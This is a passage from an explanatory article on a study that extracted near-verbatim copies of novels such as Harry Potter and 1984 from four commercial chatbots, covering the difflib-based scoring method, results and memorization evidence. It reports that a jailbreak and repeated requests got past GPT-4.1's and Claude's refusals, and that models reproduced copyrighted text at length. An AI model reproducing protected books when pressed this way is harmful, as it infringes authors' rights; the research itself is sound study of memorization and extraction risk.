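They also converted characters that look the same but have different computer codes to a common form. The program then split each text into words at spaces and line breaks.

This clean-up leaves other punctuation attached to the words, so "door" and "door," count as different words. British and American spellings such as "grey" and "gray" also count as different words. The spacing around dashes is left unchanged. If the book has "door — he" and the output has "door—he", the program counts three words in the book and one in the output, and none of them match.

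### Finding the shared runs

The program that finds the matches is called SequenceMatcher and is part of *difflib*. It works as follows:

1. It finds the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts.
2. It takes the part of the book before that run and the part of the output before it, and looks for the longest run that those two parts share.
3. It does the same with the parts after the run.
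4. It repeats the search in the pieces that remain until it finds no more matches.

The program records each run as a block, noting where it starts in the book, where it starts in the output, and how many words it contains. If two runs are equally long, the program takes the one that starts earlier in the first text. If they start at the same point there, it takes the one that starts earlier in the second text.

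If the longest run comes from the middle of chapter 5, the program then compares the text before that run in the book only with the text before it in the output. The blocks therefore appear in the same order in both texts, and no word of the book can belong to more than one block.

The method is greedy, meaning it takes the longest run available at each stage without checking whether another choice would lead to more matches overall. An alternative is to find the smallest set of edits that turns one text into the other. According to Python's documentation, such comparisons are often counter-intuitive because they line up chance matches, sometimes "100 pages apart". A long unbroken run is much less likely to be matched to the wrong place.

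### Merging blocks and dropping short ones

A single changed word splits a copied passage into two blocks. The researchers therefore merged neighboring blocks that were close together, and then dropped any that were still too short. To decide whether to merge two blocks, their program counts the unmatched words between them in the book, $g_B$, and in the output, $g_G$. It merges the blocks if both of these conditions hold:

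$$\max(g_B, g_G) \le \text{gap limit}$$

$$|g_B - g_G| \le \text{difference limit}$$

The gap limit ensures that the blocks are close together in both texts. The difference limit prevents a merge where the model has added or left out more than a few words. The program goes through the blocks twice, with different limits:

| Pass | Gap limit | Difference limit | Shortest block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
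| First | 2 words | 1 word | 20 words |
| Second | 10 words | 3 words | 100 words |

The length of a merged block is the number of matching words in it. Words in the gaps never count, even when the difference is trivial.

The first pass repairs small breaks, such as a changed spelling or a missing comma, and then removes the stray matches that any two English texts share. The second pass can then allow wider gaps. If the program allowed ten-word gaps from the start, it could join chance matches of common words like "the" and "and", which are seldom far apart. With only the strict merge and a 100-word minimum, it would lose copied passages that formatting differences had split.

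Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a passage from *Frankenstein* that Claude reproduced. Differences in formatting broke the passage into six runs. The first pass joined four of them, leaving three blocks of at least 20 words each, and the second pass joined those three into one block. That block covers 150 words of the book. Only the 141 words that match, or 94%, count toward the score, although many readers would call the passage a complete copy.

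### From blocks to a score

The researchers add up the lengths of the blocks that remain after the second pass and call the total *m*. They calculate three figures from it:

$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{\text{words in the book}}$$

$$\text{missing} = \text{words in the book} - m$$

$$\text{additional} = \text{words in the output} - m$$

In a hypothetical example, a book has 500 words and an output has 480. SequenceMatcher finds four matching blocks, of 60, 15, 40 and 70 words. One unmatched word in each text separates the first and second blocks. The second and third blocks are six words apart in the book and seven in the output, and the third and fourth are 40 words apart in the book and 55 in the output.

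| Step | Blocks, in words |
|---|---|
| Find shared runs | 60, 15, 40, 70 |
| First merge | 75, 40, 70 |
| Drop blocks under 20 words | 75, 40, 70 |
| Second merge | 115, 70 |
| Drop blocks under 100 words | 115 |

In the first pass, the program merges the 60-word and 15-word blocks because the gap between them is one word in each text. Without this merge, the 15-word block would have been too short to keep. The next gap, six words in one text and seven in the other, is too wide for the first pass but narrow enough for the second, which merges the 75-word and 40-word blocks into one of 115. The last gap is too wide for either pass, so the 70-word block stays separate, and the program drops it.

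The total *m* is therefore 115, and nv-recall is 115/500, or 23%. The four original blocks contain 185 words, so 37% of the book's words matched before the program dropped anything. The missing count is 500 − 115 = 385, and the additional count is 480 − 115 = 365.

Both of those counts include the 70-word block, even though the model reproduced it exactly. The program treats the block as missing from the output and also as extra text not from the book. "Missing" and "additional" are therefore upper estimates of what the model left out and what it made up.

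The score can also change abruptly. If the first block in the example had been 44 words long instead of 60, the merged block would have had 99 words, so the program would have dropped it. Nv-recall would then have been 0%, although 34% of the book's words matched.

### How the researchers chose the limits

Ahmed and colleagues used the standard 50-token test as a reference point. The 20-word minimum in the first pass is about half as long as that test's target suffix, and the 100-word minimum in the second is more than two and a half times as long. They chose 100 words so that memorization would be by far the most plausible explanation for any passage they counted.

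The team tried several combinations of limits. For each one, they looked at how the scores changed, how long the remaining blocks were, and how closely their text matched the book. They also read the books and outputs side by side. They concluded that lower minimum lengths and a wider gap in the second pass would also have been reasonable. They chose the strictest combination tested that still kept long passages broken up only by punctuation, and used it for every book and model.

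Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data may pick the version that gives the most impressive result. The Stanford–Yale team chose strict limits over looser ones that it also considered reasonable, and looser limits would generally have raised the scores. But the team does not report scores under the other settings, so readers cannot tell how much the choice matters for a given book. It should matter a great deal where a model's copy was patchy, but little where the model reproduced thousands of words at a stretch.

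The first merge sets no minimum length for the runs it joins, so a 20-word block could in principle consist of 20 single words, each separated from the next by two wrong words. To prevent this, the researchers considered allowing a merge only if the words in the gap were nearly the same in both texts, measured by the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace. They left this check out because it made no substantive difference to their measurements.

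Some of the team's runs also suggest that the method does not count loose resemblance as near-verbatim recall. Grok wrote 26,454 words when asked for *Beloved* and 25,965 when asked for *The Da Vinci Code*. Gemini wrote 16,979 for *The Da Vinci Code*. The program found no block long enough to keep in any of the three outputs, although text of this kind often repeats a novel's characters and plot.

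### How Python treats very common words

By default, SequenceMatcher ignores "popular" words when it searches for matches, which could affect the results. It does this only when the second of the two texts has at least 200 words. A word is popular if its appearances after the first make up more than 1% of that text. In a novel, "the", "and" and "to" would normally be popular words.

Tim Peters, a Python developer, added this rule in 2002 to save time and described it as experimental. It can save a lot of time on a novel. If "the" makes up 5% of the words in each of two 100,000-word texts, it appears 5,000 times in each, and a program that considers every possible pairing must check 25 million pairs for that word alone.

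The rule can also cause serious errors. In the bug report *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences* (2008), a user called hagna described two clearly matching strings in which the program found no match. Python's developers traced the problem to Peters's rule. One of them compared an "x" followed by 199 "y"s with a string of 199 "y"s, and got a similarity of 0.9975. When he added one more "y" to the second string, the similarity fell to 0. The second string now had 200 letters, so the rule applied and the program ignored every "y". The same thing happens with DNA sequences, which have only four letters, all common. Peters agreed in 2010 that the most pressing thing was to "give people a way to turn the damn thing off", and the developers added a switch. A newer version of Python's documentation recommends considering whether to turn the rule off, depending on the data.

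Ahmed and colleagues do not mention the switch when describing their procedure. They may well have left the rule on, since it is on by default and makes comparing whole books much faster.

Difflib's treatment of popular words should make almost no difference for long blocks. The team compared words, and most of the different words in a novel are far too rare to count as popular. According to Python's *Source code for difflib*, the program first finds the longest shared run that contains no popular words, then extends it in both directions for as long as the two texts agree, including popular words. If a model has reproduced 1,000 words without an error, the longest stretch without a popular word may be only a dozen words long, but the program extends it to all 1,000.

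The program can miss short fragments made up only of popular words. Suppose that, in the middle of a copied passage, the book has "roof of the house" and the output has "top of the building". With the rule off, the program matches "of the", and the first pass closes the one-word gap on each side. With the rule on, the program skips "of the", which leaves a four-word gap, too wide for the first pass. The second pass can still close that gap if there are at least 20 matching words on each side, and the score loses only two words. If one side has fewer than 20, the program drops that side, and the remaining passage could fall below 100 words.

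The rule affects more words when the output is short. GPT-4.1's text for the fourth Harry Potter book has 206 words. If the researchers entered that output as the second text, any word that appears in it four times would count as popular. Even then, the program would extend a long run in the usual way. Leaving the rule on most likely made some scores very slightly too low.

### What the score leaves out

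Copied text in a model's output may not count toward nv-recall, for example if it appears out of order. If a model produced 5,000 words of chapter 2 and then 4,000 words of chapter 1, SequenceMatcher would match the longer passage first. Chapter 1 comes before that passage in the book but after it in the output, so the program would never compare the two copies of chapter 1. The 4,000 words would count as both missing and additional.

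Repetition can have a similar effect. The program counts each part of the book once, however often the model repeats it, and adds any further copies to the additional count. But a repeated passage can also cause the program to miss text that appears only once. Suppose a model copies chapter 1 with some mistakes, then copies chapter 2, and then reproduces chapter 1 perfectly. If the perfect copy contains the longest run, the program matches that one. Chapter 2 comes after chapter 1 in the book but before the matched copy in the output, so the program doesn't count it as recalled. Ahmed and colleagues note that running the procedure again on the unmatched text could find such cases, but the scores they report come from a single comparison.

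The minimum lengths exclude the most text when errors are frequent and more than a word or two long. If a model copied 19 words correctly, got one wrong, and repeated this pattern through the whole book, the first pass would merge everything and nv-recall would be about 95%. If the model instead got three words wrong after every 19, the gaps would be too wide for the first pass to merge, and every run would be one word too short to keep. Nv-recall would then be 0%, although about 86% of the words would be correct.

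The score also depends on the length of the book file. The researchers do not describe removing extra material, such as the foreword in the *1984* file or the stray chapter at the end of the first Harry Potter file. If the book's length includes those words, a model that reproduced the novel perfectly and then stopped would score less than 100%.

All these features lower the score, so nv-recall is a cautious estimate of how much of a book is in the output. It does not measure the quality of the copy. The calculation divides by the length of the book, so text that the model adds or repeats does not lower the score. Claude's output for *The Great Gatsby* scores 97.5%, even though the researchers' side-by-side comparison shows extensive repetition over 19 pages.

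To find out how much of an output came from the book, one can divide *m* by the length of the output instead. The results for *The Hobbit*, a novel of 95,343 words, show how different the two measures can be:

| Model | Words in output | Words counted (*m*) | Share of book (nv-recall) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 167,153 | 66,891 | 70.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,721 | 4,921 | 5.2% | 86.0% |

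Claude reproduced far more of the novel, but its output contains 100,262 additional words. Gemini's output is mostly copied text, but so short that it could not have scored more than 6% even if every word had matched.

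## How much of each book was recovered

Ahmed and colleagues ran the second phase on 45 model-book pairs. They recovered 10% of the book or less in 34 of these runs, and the median was 2.0%. Of the eleven runs above 10%, eight used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two used Grok 3 and one used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table gives nv-recall, the share of a book's words that appear in long, closely matching blocks of the output. The books are sorted by Llama 3.1 70B's coverage, highest first. A dash means there was no second-phase run. The first row uses the percentages from the paper's main text, which are slightly higher than those in its appendix.

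| Book | Words in book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, first book | 82,382 | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,177 | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *Harry Potter*, fourth book | 198,267 | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Frankenstein* | 69,704 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *1984* | 100,024 | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
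| *The Hobbit* | 95,343 | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 73,566 | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 292,416 | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Catch-22* | 174,344 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | – |
| *The Hunger Games* | 99,964 | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 97,759 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 139,537 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |

Claude returned more than 94% of the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*, which are under copyright in the United States, and of *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, which are not. It also returned 70% of *The Hobbit* and about a third each of the fourth Harry Potter novel and *The Hunger Games*. It returned 2% or less of *Beloved*, *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*.

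No other model returned more than 15% of any book except the first Harry Potter book. That book accounts for about 76% of all the words the researchers recovered from Gemini and 63% of those from Grok. The paper's opening chart and the summary on the project's web page show results for this book alone. Someone who saw only those results would greatly overestimate how much of the other eleven books Gemini and Grok returned.

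The four nearly complete copies have gaps. By the researchers' count, which tends to overstate what is missing, Claude left out 1,205 words of *The Great Gatsby*, 3,990 of *Frankenstein* and 4,512 of *1984*. Some of the words counted as missing from *1984* may belong to the foreword in the Books3 file.

### Which books Claude reproduced

Claude's scores follow Llama's coverage quite closely. Llama had memorized more than two-thirds of the text in six of the twelve books, and Claude returned at least 70% of each of these except the fourth Harry Potter novel, where the limit on requests ruled out a score above 49%. Claude returned no more than a third of any of the other six.

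The rank correlation between the two sets of figures is about 0.87, where 1 would mean that both models ranked the twelve books in the same order. *The Hunger Games* is the clearest exception. Llama's coverage was lower for it than for *Catch-22*, but Claude returned about a third of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Catch-22*.

Meta and Anthropic trained their models separately, so the agreement most likely arose because both sets of training data contained many copies of the same famous books. The agreement does not extend to every model. Gemini returned no countable text from the fourth Harry Potter novel, although Llama's coverage of that book was 88.7%.

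The first phase was a much poorer guide to how much of a book Claude would return. Claude continued the openings of *Beloved* and *Catch-22* perfectly, but then returned only 2.0% of *Beloved* and, of the 174,344 words in *Catch-22*, only 243 that the researchers could count. *Beloved* was one of six books that passed on the sixth attempt, and the scores for the other five went as high as 97.5%, for *The Great Gatsby*. The first Harry Potter book took 258 attempts, more than any of these, and came back almost whole. This pattern would make sense if models learn many famous opening lines from quotations.

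### Why word counts matter beside percentages

A small percentage of a novel can be a lot of text. The 4.0% of the first Harry Potter book recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, or roughly a dozen printed pages. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok is even more text, about 3,700 words, because that novel is more than three times as long.

Because the books differ in length, a lower percentage can represent more recovered text. Claude returned 10.1% of *The Catcher in the Rye* (7,396 words) and 5.6% of *A Game of Thrones* (16,501 words). In total, the 45 runs yielded about 664,000 matching words, and Claude produced 73% of them.

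Runs with almost the same nv-recall can also be very different:

| Run | Words in output | Matching words | Share of book (nv-recall) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, *1984* | 5,064 | 3,585 | 3.6% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3, *The Catcher in the Rye* | 96,705 | 2,611 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1, *Frankenstein* | 1,801 | 1,377 | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Beloved* | 101,813 | 1,957 | 2.0% | 1.9% |

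GPT-4.1 reproduced *1984* and *Frankenstein* for most of each run before refusing to continue, so its low scores on those books mainly reflect how early the runs ended. Grok and Claude wrote more words than the novels contain, but hardly any of those words matched the originals. Their low scores are better evidence that the models could not reproduce the rest of the book from its opening, although they might have done better from another starting point.

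At least five of the low scores each come from a single block of matching text. Grok's block from the fourth Harry Potter novel has exactly 100 matching words, the minimum that the researchers accepted, so one more wrong word would have reduced the score to zero. GPT-4.1's run on *The Hunger Games* produced only 132 words before it ended, and 108 of them matched. Comparing such scores with one another makes little sense, since the difference between 0% and 0.1% may depend on a word or two.

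### The longest passages

For four of the books, Ahmed and colleagues also report the longest block that each model produced, measured in matching words:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, first book | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | 0 |

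The longest recovered passage, 9,070 words, came from Gemini and covers about a ninth of the first Harry Potter book. Gemini's replies in that run averaged about 440 words, so a passage of this length would span about 20 replies, with only requests to continue between them.

The scoring program merges blocks separated by short gaps, so a long block can contain small errors, but a single larger error splits a passage into two blocks. This is how Claude could return more of the Harry Potter book than Gemini even though its longest block was shorter.

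The longest exact string that the 2023 study of ChatGPT recovered was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words. Gemini's longest block is more than ten times as long. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2023 study, which required exact matches and did not try to recover whole books.

Long blocks also appear in runs that recovered little of the book. Grok returned only 7.2% of *The Hobbit*, but its longest block has 1,816 words, more than a quarter of all the matching text. Claude's longest block from *A Game of Thrones* has 1,091 words, although Claude returned less than 6% of that novel.

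### Two sets of figures for the same runs

The paper gives two different scores for each model on the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The 95.8% in the main text must be based on a different word count from the appendix's, because rounding cannot explain the difference. The appendix lists the book at 82,382 words and Claude's output at 78,422. A score of 95.8% would require 78,922 matching words, 500 more than Claude wrote.

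Ahmed and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but most of it may come from the length used for the book. Dividing the matching words listed in the appendix by a length of about 79,350 words gives 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, exactly as in the main text. The length in the appendix is about 3,000 words greater. The Books3 file ends with a stray chapter from the second Harry Potter novel, and the researchers may have removed that chapter for one calculation but not the other.

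Grok's figure fits less well, because the shorter length would give 71.7% instead of 70.3%. It would fit if Grok had continued into the second novel and about 1,100 of its matching words came from the stray chapter. That is a guess, and there could also be a mistake in one of the two places.

The researchers write in their summary that Claude's output recovered over 94% of four books, but by the appendix's figures this is true of only three. The fourth, the Harry Potter novel, is at 92.3%, which is still a nearly complete copy.

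The paper also gives inconsistent results for GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*. The main text reports no matching words, while the appendix lists 226, which would be one or two copied passages, since only blocks of at least 100 words count. The cost given for the run differs too, at $0.16 in the main text and $0.38 in the appendix, so the two sets of figures may describe different runs.

The 226 words are less than 0.1% of the novel. The discrepancy matters mainly because the researchers use this run as their example of a model that writes about a book without copying it. If the appendix is right, the model copied a small part of its output from the book.

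### Text that imitates the books

The 45 runs produced about 2.04 million words. Roughly 1.38 million of them, or two-thirds, did not count as matching. Some of this remainder is copied text that the scoring method misses, but much of it is new writing that uses the novels' characters, plots and themes. The researchers found such writing from all four models and for every book.

To find examples in GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones*, the researchers picked random points in the output and looked at the surrounding text. The examples include the fight with Ser Waymar. In one, a figure comes out of the woods in front of the characters, as in the novel. GPT-4.1's sentence begins "A shadow emerged from the trees", sharing its first five words with Martin's, which begins "A shadow emerged from the dark".

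Nv-recall doesn't count matches this short. A plot summary would be enough to produce most of the resemblance, so this kind of imitation is weak evidence that a model has memorized the text.

Grok produced the most unmatched text. When the researchers asked for *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote 251,025 words, nearly the length of the novel, but only 3,749 of them matched the book. The researchers read parts of such outputs but did not measure how closely the outputs follow the books, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the examples.

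### Nine settings for Gemini

Gemini often repeated text it had already written, so the researchers adjusted two settings that make a model less likely to reuse its earlier words. They tried nine combinations on the first Harry Potter book and used the one with the highest nv-recall for the main run on every book.

The team later tried all nine combinations on all twelve books. The amount recovered from a book could vary considerably between combinations, and the one that worked best for Harry Potter was not always the best for other books. For *The Great Gatsby*, at least one other combination recovered more than the 9.4% in the table.

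Reply lengths also suggest that the chosen settings suited Harry Potter unusually well. Gemini's replies averaged about 440 words for that book, but only 24 to 30 words for *The Great Gatsby*, *Frankenstein*, *The Hobbit* and the fourth Harry Potter novel. Its output for *The Hobbit* was short but mostly copied, so Gemini may well have memorized much more of the book than the 5.2% it returned.

One possible cause is the settings. A novel repeats its characters' names and common words, so a setting that discourages repetition can steer a model away from the correct next word. The researchers do not say why the replies were so short, and a safeguard could also have cut them off.

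The 76.8% for Harry Potter has the opposite problem, because it is the highest of nine scores from different settings. If nine scores varied only by chance and followed a bell curve, the highest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Some of the variation here must come from real differences between the settings, but a single new run could easily score lower. One successful run is enough to show that someone can extract three-quarters of the book from Gemini, but 76.8% is a poor estimate of what a typical user would get.

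### Restarting GPT-4.1 at each chapter

The researchers restarted the extraction at each chapter to find out whether GPT-4.1 had memorized more than it returned before refusing. They used the chapter's first sentence as the seed, looked for a version of the jailbreak that worked, and asked for the rest of the chapter.

They also repeated requests that GPT-4.1 had refused. Its refusals were inconsistent, and it sometimes complied with exactly the same request later.

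For each book, the researchers combined the matching blocks from all the chapters, counting overlapping text only once. This recovered more of the books than the main runs did. GPT-4.1 must therefore have memorized text beyond the first chapter that the original procedure did not reach, and its low scores in the table depend more on when it refused than on how much text it had memorized.

The higher scores from the chapter-by-chapter version required much more help. The first Harry Potter novel has 17 chapters, so the researchers had to supply text from 17 places in the book instead of one. Each new seed also puts the model back on the correct text, so a serious mistake in chapter 2 can ruin only the rest of that chapter. In the main procedure, such a mistake can prevent the model from ever returning to the book.

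Starting from a single opening shows how much of a book someone could obtain without already having a copy, while restarting at every chapter gives a better idea of how much the model has memorized. The researchers ran the chapter-by-chapter version only on GPT-4.1, so its results cannot be compared with the other models' scores in the main table. Claude might also have returned more of *Beloved* or *Catch-22* if they had restarted it at each chapter.

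### Why the scores do not rank the models

Claude has the highest figure in the first row of the table and GPT-4.1 the lowest, but Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that Claude memorizes more than the other models in general, or that any of the four is more resistant to extraction.

For most pairings, the researchers made only one run with the final settings. Where they made several, they generally reported the one that recovered the most. The table therefore doesn't show how much a score would vary between runs, and GPT-4.1's inconsistent refusals and Gemini's sensitivity to its settings suggest the variation could be large. A difference of a few percentage points, such as that between Gemini and Grok on Harry Potter, could easily be due to chance.

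The researchers also treated the models differently. They did not use the jailbreak on Gemini and Grok, and they acknowledge that doing so might have changed how much they recovered. They tuned each model's settings separately and allowed Claude far more requests than the others. These choices were sensible for testing whether extraction was possible at all, but a fair comparison would have required the same treatment for every model, or at least equal effort to find the best treatment for each. The researchers also lost some of Grok's runs to server errors.

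Cooper had already examined this problem with another group of researchers in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They argue that attack success rates, the usual measure of how often attempts to get around a system's safeguards work, often do not support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is better, because they compare unlike things or do not measure what they are supposed to.

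Both faults would affect a ranking based on nv-recall. GPT-4.1's score on Harry Potter depends mostly on when the model refused, and Claude's score on the fourth Harry Potter novel depends partly on the limit on requests. Gemini's score on *The Hobbit* may depend on settings that the researchers chose for another book. None of these scores cleanly measures how much of the book the model had memorized.

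Comparisons between books within one model are more reliable, because the researchers kept each model's settings the same for every book, except for a higher limit on requests for *The Hobbit* with Claude. The gap between Claude's 97.5% for *The Great Gatsby* and its 2.0% for *Beloved* is far too wide to come from small differences between runs. The researchers say that comparing the models themselves would require a much larger study under more controlled conditions.

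## Why long matches count as evidence of memorization

The four companies have not published their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues could not look up whether the thirteen books were in it. They inferred from the outputs that the models had trained on the text that came back. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's output contains at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly.
2. A model that had never seen the passage would be extremely unlikely to write it.
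3. The researchers did not supply the passage, because they gave the model only the book's opening words.
4. The passage must therefore have come from the model's weights, and it can only have got there through training.

Most other ways of showing that a model was trained on a particular text look for signs that it predicts the text unusually well. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such a test proves little unless we know how often it wrongly flags texts that weren't in the training data. Outsiders can't measure this for a commercial model because they don't know what it was trained on and can't train another copy without the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues consider extraction one of the few sound alternatives.

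### How chance matches disappear with length

Fluent models often write common phrases, and some of those phrases will also appear in any given novel. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives "two cups on the table" as an example. Each additional word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so coincidence soon stops being a reasonable explanation for a match. Researchers usually set the threshold for evidence of memorization at 50 tokens, or 37 to 38 words.

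Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this effect in OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the model had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the text that followed exactly. The model always took the most probable next token, as the commercial models should have done at temperature 0.

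OLMo reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. It reproduced 50-token continuations for 0.74% of the training passages and for only one of the 5,000 others, a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

Novels are probably harder to guess than encyclopedia entries. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel from 2025, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only one of about 62,000 passages outside the copyright notice had a probability above $10^{-16}$ for its last 50 tokens, even with long prefixes. For that passage, the average probability per token was

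$$(10^{-16})^{1/50} \approx 0.48$$

A 100-word passage has about 135 tokens. If all of it were as predictable as the most predictable passage in Henry's novel, a model drawing tokens at random would produce it with probability $0.48^{135}$, or about $10^{-43}$.

In the 2023 study of ChatGPT, exact matches of 50 tokens counted as evidence of memorization, and other researchers accepted the results. Ahmed and colleagues require 100 words but allow small gaps between them, so the two minimums are not quite comparable. A block that only just reaches 100 words is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests. The main findings do not depend on such blocks, since the longest blocks run to thousands of words.

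### What the prompts could have contributed

A long match isn't evidence of memorization if the prompt supplied the text. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked a chatbot version of OLMo to repeat passages after them, it did so equally often whether or not it had trained on them. They also used an automated search to find a prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a sentence the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. A model can therefore output a sentence it has never seen if someone looks hard enough for the right prompt.

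For Claude and GPT-4.1, the first phase of the book study resembles such a search, with up to 10,000 attempts per book. The random changes to the instruction contained nothing from the book, but with so many attempts, a short match could conceivably be luck. This is a good reason not to count passing this phase as extraction.

In the second phase, the program kept every reply, whether or not it matched the book. A lucky first reply could not have made the next 70,000 words match. Reporting the best of a few runs also barely weakens the evidence when a chance match is this unlikely.

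### The negative control

A negative control is a test that should give no result, which here means a test on a book the models cannot have memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that such texts are hard to find because models train on huge collections of web pages, where copies of the same text turn up in many places. A new book is the safest choice.

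Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which came out in digital form on July 31, 2025, six months after the most recent of the models' training cutoffs. All four models failed the first phase. The failures of Claude and GPT-4.1 are a useful check on the jailbreak, because 10,000 attempts did not produce the novel's next few words by luck. Gemini and Grok received only the plain instruction, so their failures are less informative.

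Because the novel failed the first phase, the researchers never ran the second phase on it or calculated its nv-recall. The control therefore does not test whether the rules for merging and dropping blocks would find false matches in a long output. A first-phase failure also does not show whether a model has never seen a book or has seen it but not memorized it. *The Duchess War* failed on all four models, although it is in Books3.

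In September 2026, Cooper criticized another group for not running its full measuring procedure on books published after the models' training. The control in the January study only partly meets that standard. The first phase is part of the procedure, so the procedure arguably did run on Brown's novel, and it gave the correct result, no extraction. But the paper's scores come from the second phase, which wasn't run on that novel. The team could easily have asked each model for 50,000 words of the book and scored the result.

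Cooper and colleagues had tested the same novel much more thoroughly on open-weight models. They calculated probabilities throughout the book for 14 models and found nothing extractable except boilerplate such as the copyright notice. This result supports the general argument that models do not reproduce unseen novels, though the experiment did not test the commercial models or nv-recall.

Even a new book can contain old text. *Careless People*, a 2025 memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, opens with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, and the Llama study's method correctly flagged the quotation as memorized. For a stricter comparison, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later paired older books with new ones by the same authors. They matched *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the series, and had to remove the newer book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".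 Ahmed and colleagues could have used such a pair to measure how much a model's familiarity with an author's style and characters raises the score.

### What the runs that scored zero show

The study's failed runs partly fill this gap, because the researchers did calculate nv-recall for them. Five runs scored zero, including Grok 3's run on *Beloved*, which produced 26,454 words. The five outputs total about 79,000 words.

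*Beloved* may well have been in Grok's training data, so this is not a true negative control. But the count would have included any false matches, so a total of zero means there were none in that output.

Choosing runs because they scored zero may make the method look better than it is, so a fairer check uses all ten runs on *Beloved*, *Catch-22* and *The Da Vinci Code*, the three books the models reproduced least well. The models wrote 361,720 words in those runs, and 3,927 of them counted as matching. Even if every match were false, coincidence would account for only about 1% of the text. In Claude's output for the first Harry Potter book, 97% of the words matched.

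### Could a model complete text it has never seen?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) presents the main evidence against treating an exact completion as proof of training. The researchers filtered certain texts out of a model's training data and found that the model could still complete some of them word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a repeat of one of these experiments, in which the model had to supply 25 tokens after seeing 25. In the repeat, many of the texts found to be memorized before filtering were software licenses and other boilerplate.

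The completions that remained after the strictest filtering include a repeated heading, a run of calendar dates, the letters of the alphabet and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. A model can produce such text by following a pattern or using facts it learned elsewhere. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues add that near-copies of the removed texts may have stayed in the training data. The objection is a good reason to distrust short or formulaic matches, but it does not explain how a model could produce a chapter of a novel such as *1984*, where no rule determines the next sentence.

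### Quotations and copies on the web

A model could also have learned a passage from quotations or copies online, as Phi 4 probably did with the famous quotations in Coates's essays. In the Llama study, the seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain widely quoted lines. Every Harry Potter passage that Cooper and colleagues extracted from Phi 4 also appeared on at least three web pages.

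A long match is evidence that the model memorized the text, wherever the text came from. If Claude learned a page of *The Hobbit* from a fan site, the page was still in its training data and can be recovered from its weights. A match with the Books3 file doesn't show that a company trained on Books3, because any sufficiently similar copy would give the same result.

The shortest recoveries, such as the 108 words that GPT-4.1 reproduced from *The Hunger Games*, could plausibly have come from scattered quotations. That is much less plausible for Gemini's 9,070-word block of Harry Potter. A simpler explanation is that the model learned from one or more complete copies, because learning the block from excerpts would have required enough overlapping passages to cover about a ninth of the novel and show how each page leads into the next.

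### Could the models have looked the books up?

Some chatbots can search the web while they answer, and one that found a book online and copied it could produce a long match without having memorized any of it. Ahmed and colleagues do not mention live web search, so readers have to judge from the other evidence whether it could explain the results.

The researchers got their main results through the companies' programming interfaces, where a developer normally has to switch search on. The settings they list for each model don't include search. Claude's token counts also make search unlikely. A search tool would normally add the text it found to the model's input, but for ten of the twelve books the recorded input is within 4% of what the conversation alone would require.

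The results also don't fit the explanation that the models were searching the web. Gemini and Grok returned at least 69% of the first Harry Potter book, which is under copyright, but less than 3% of *Frankenstein*, which is free to read on many websites. If they had been looking the books up, they should have returned more of *Frankenstein*.

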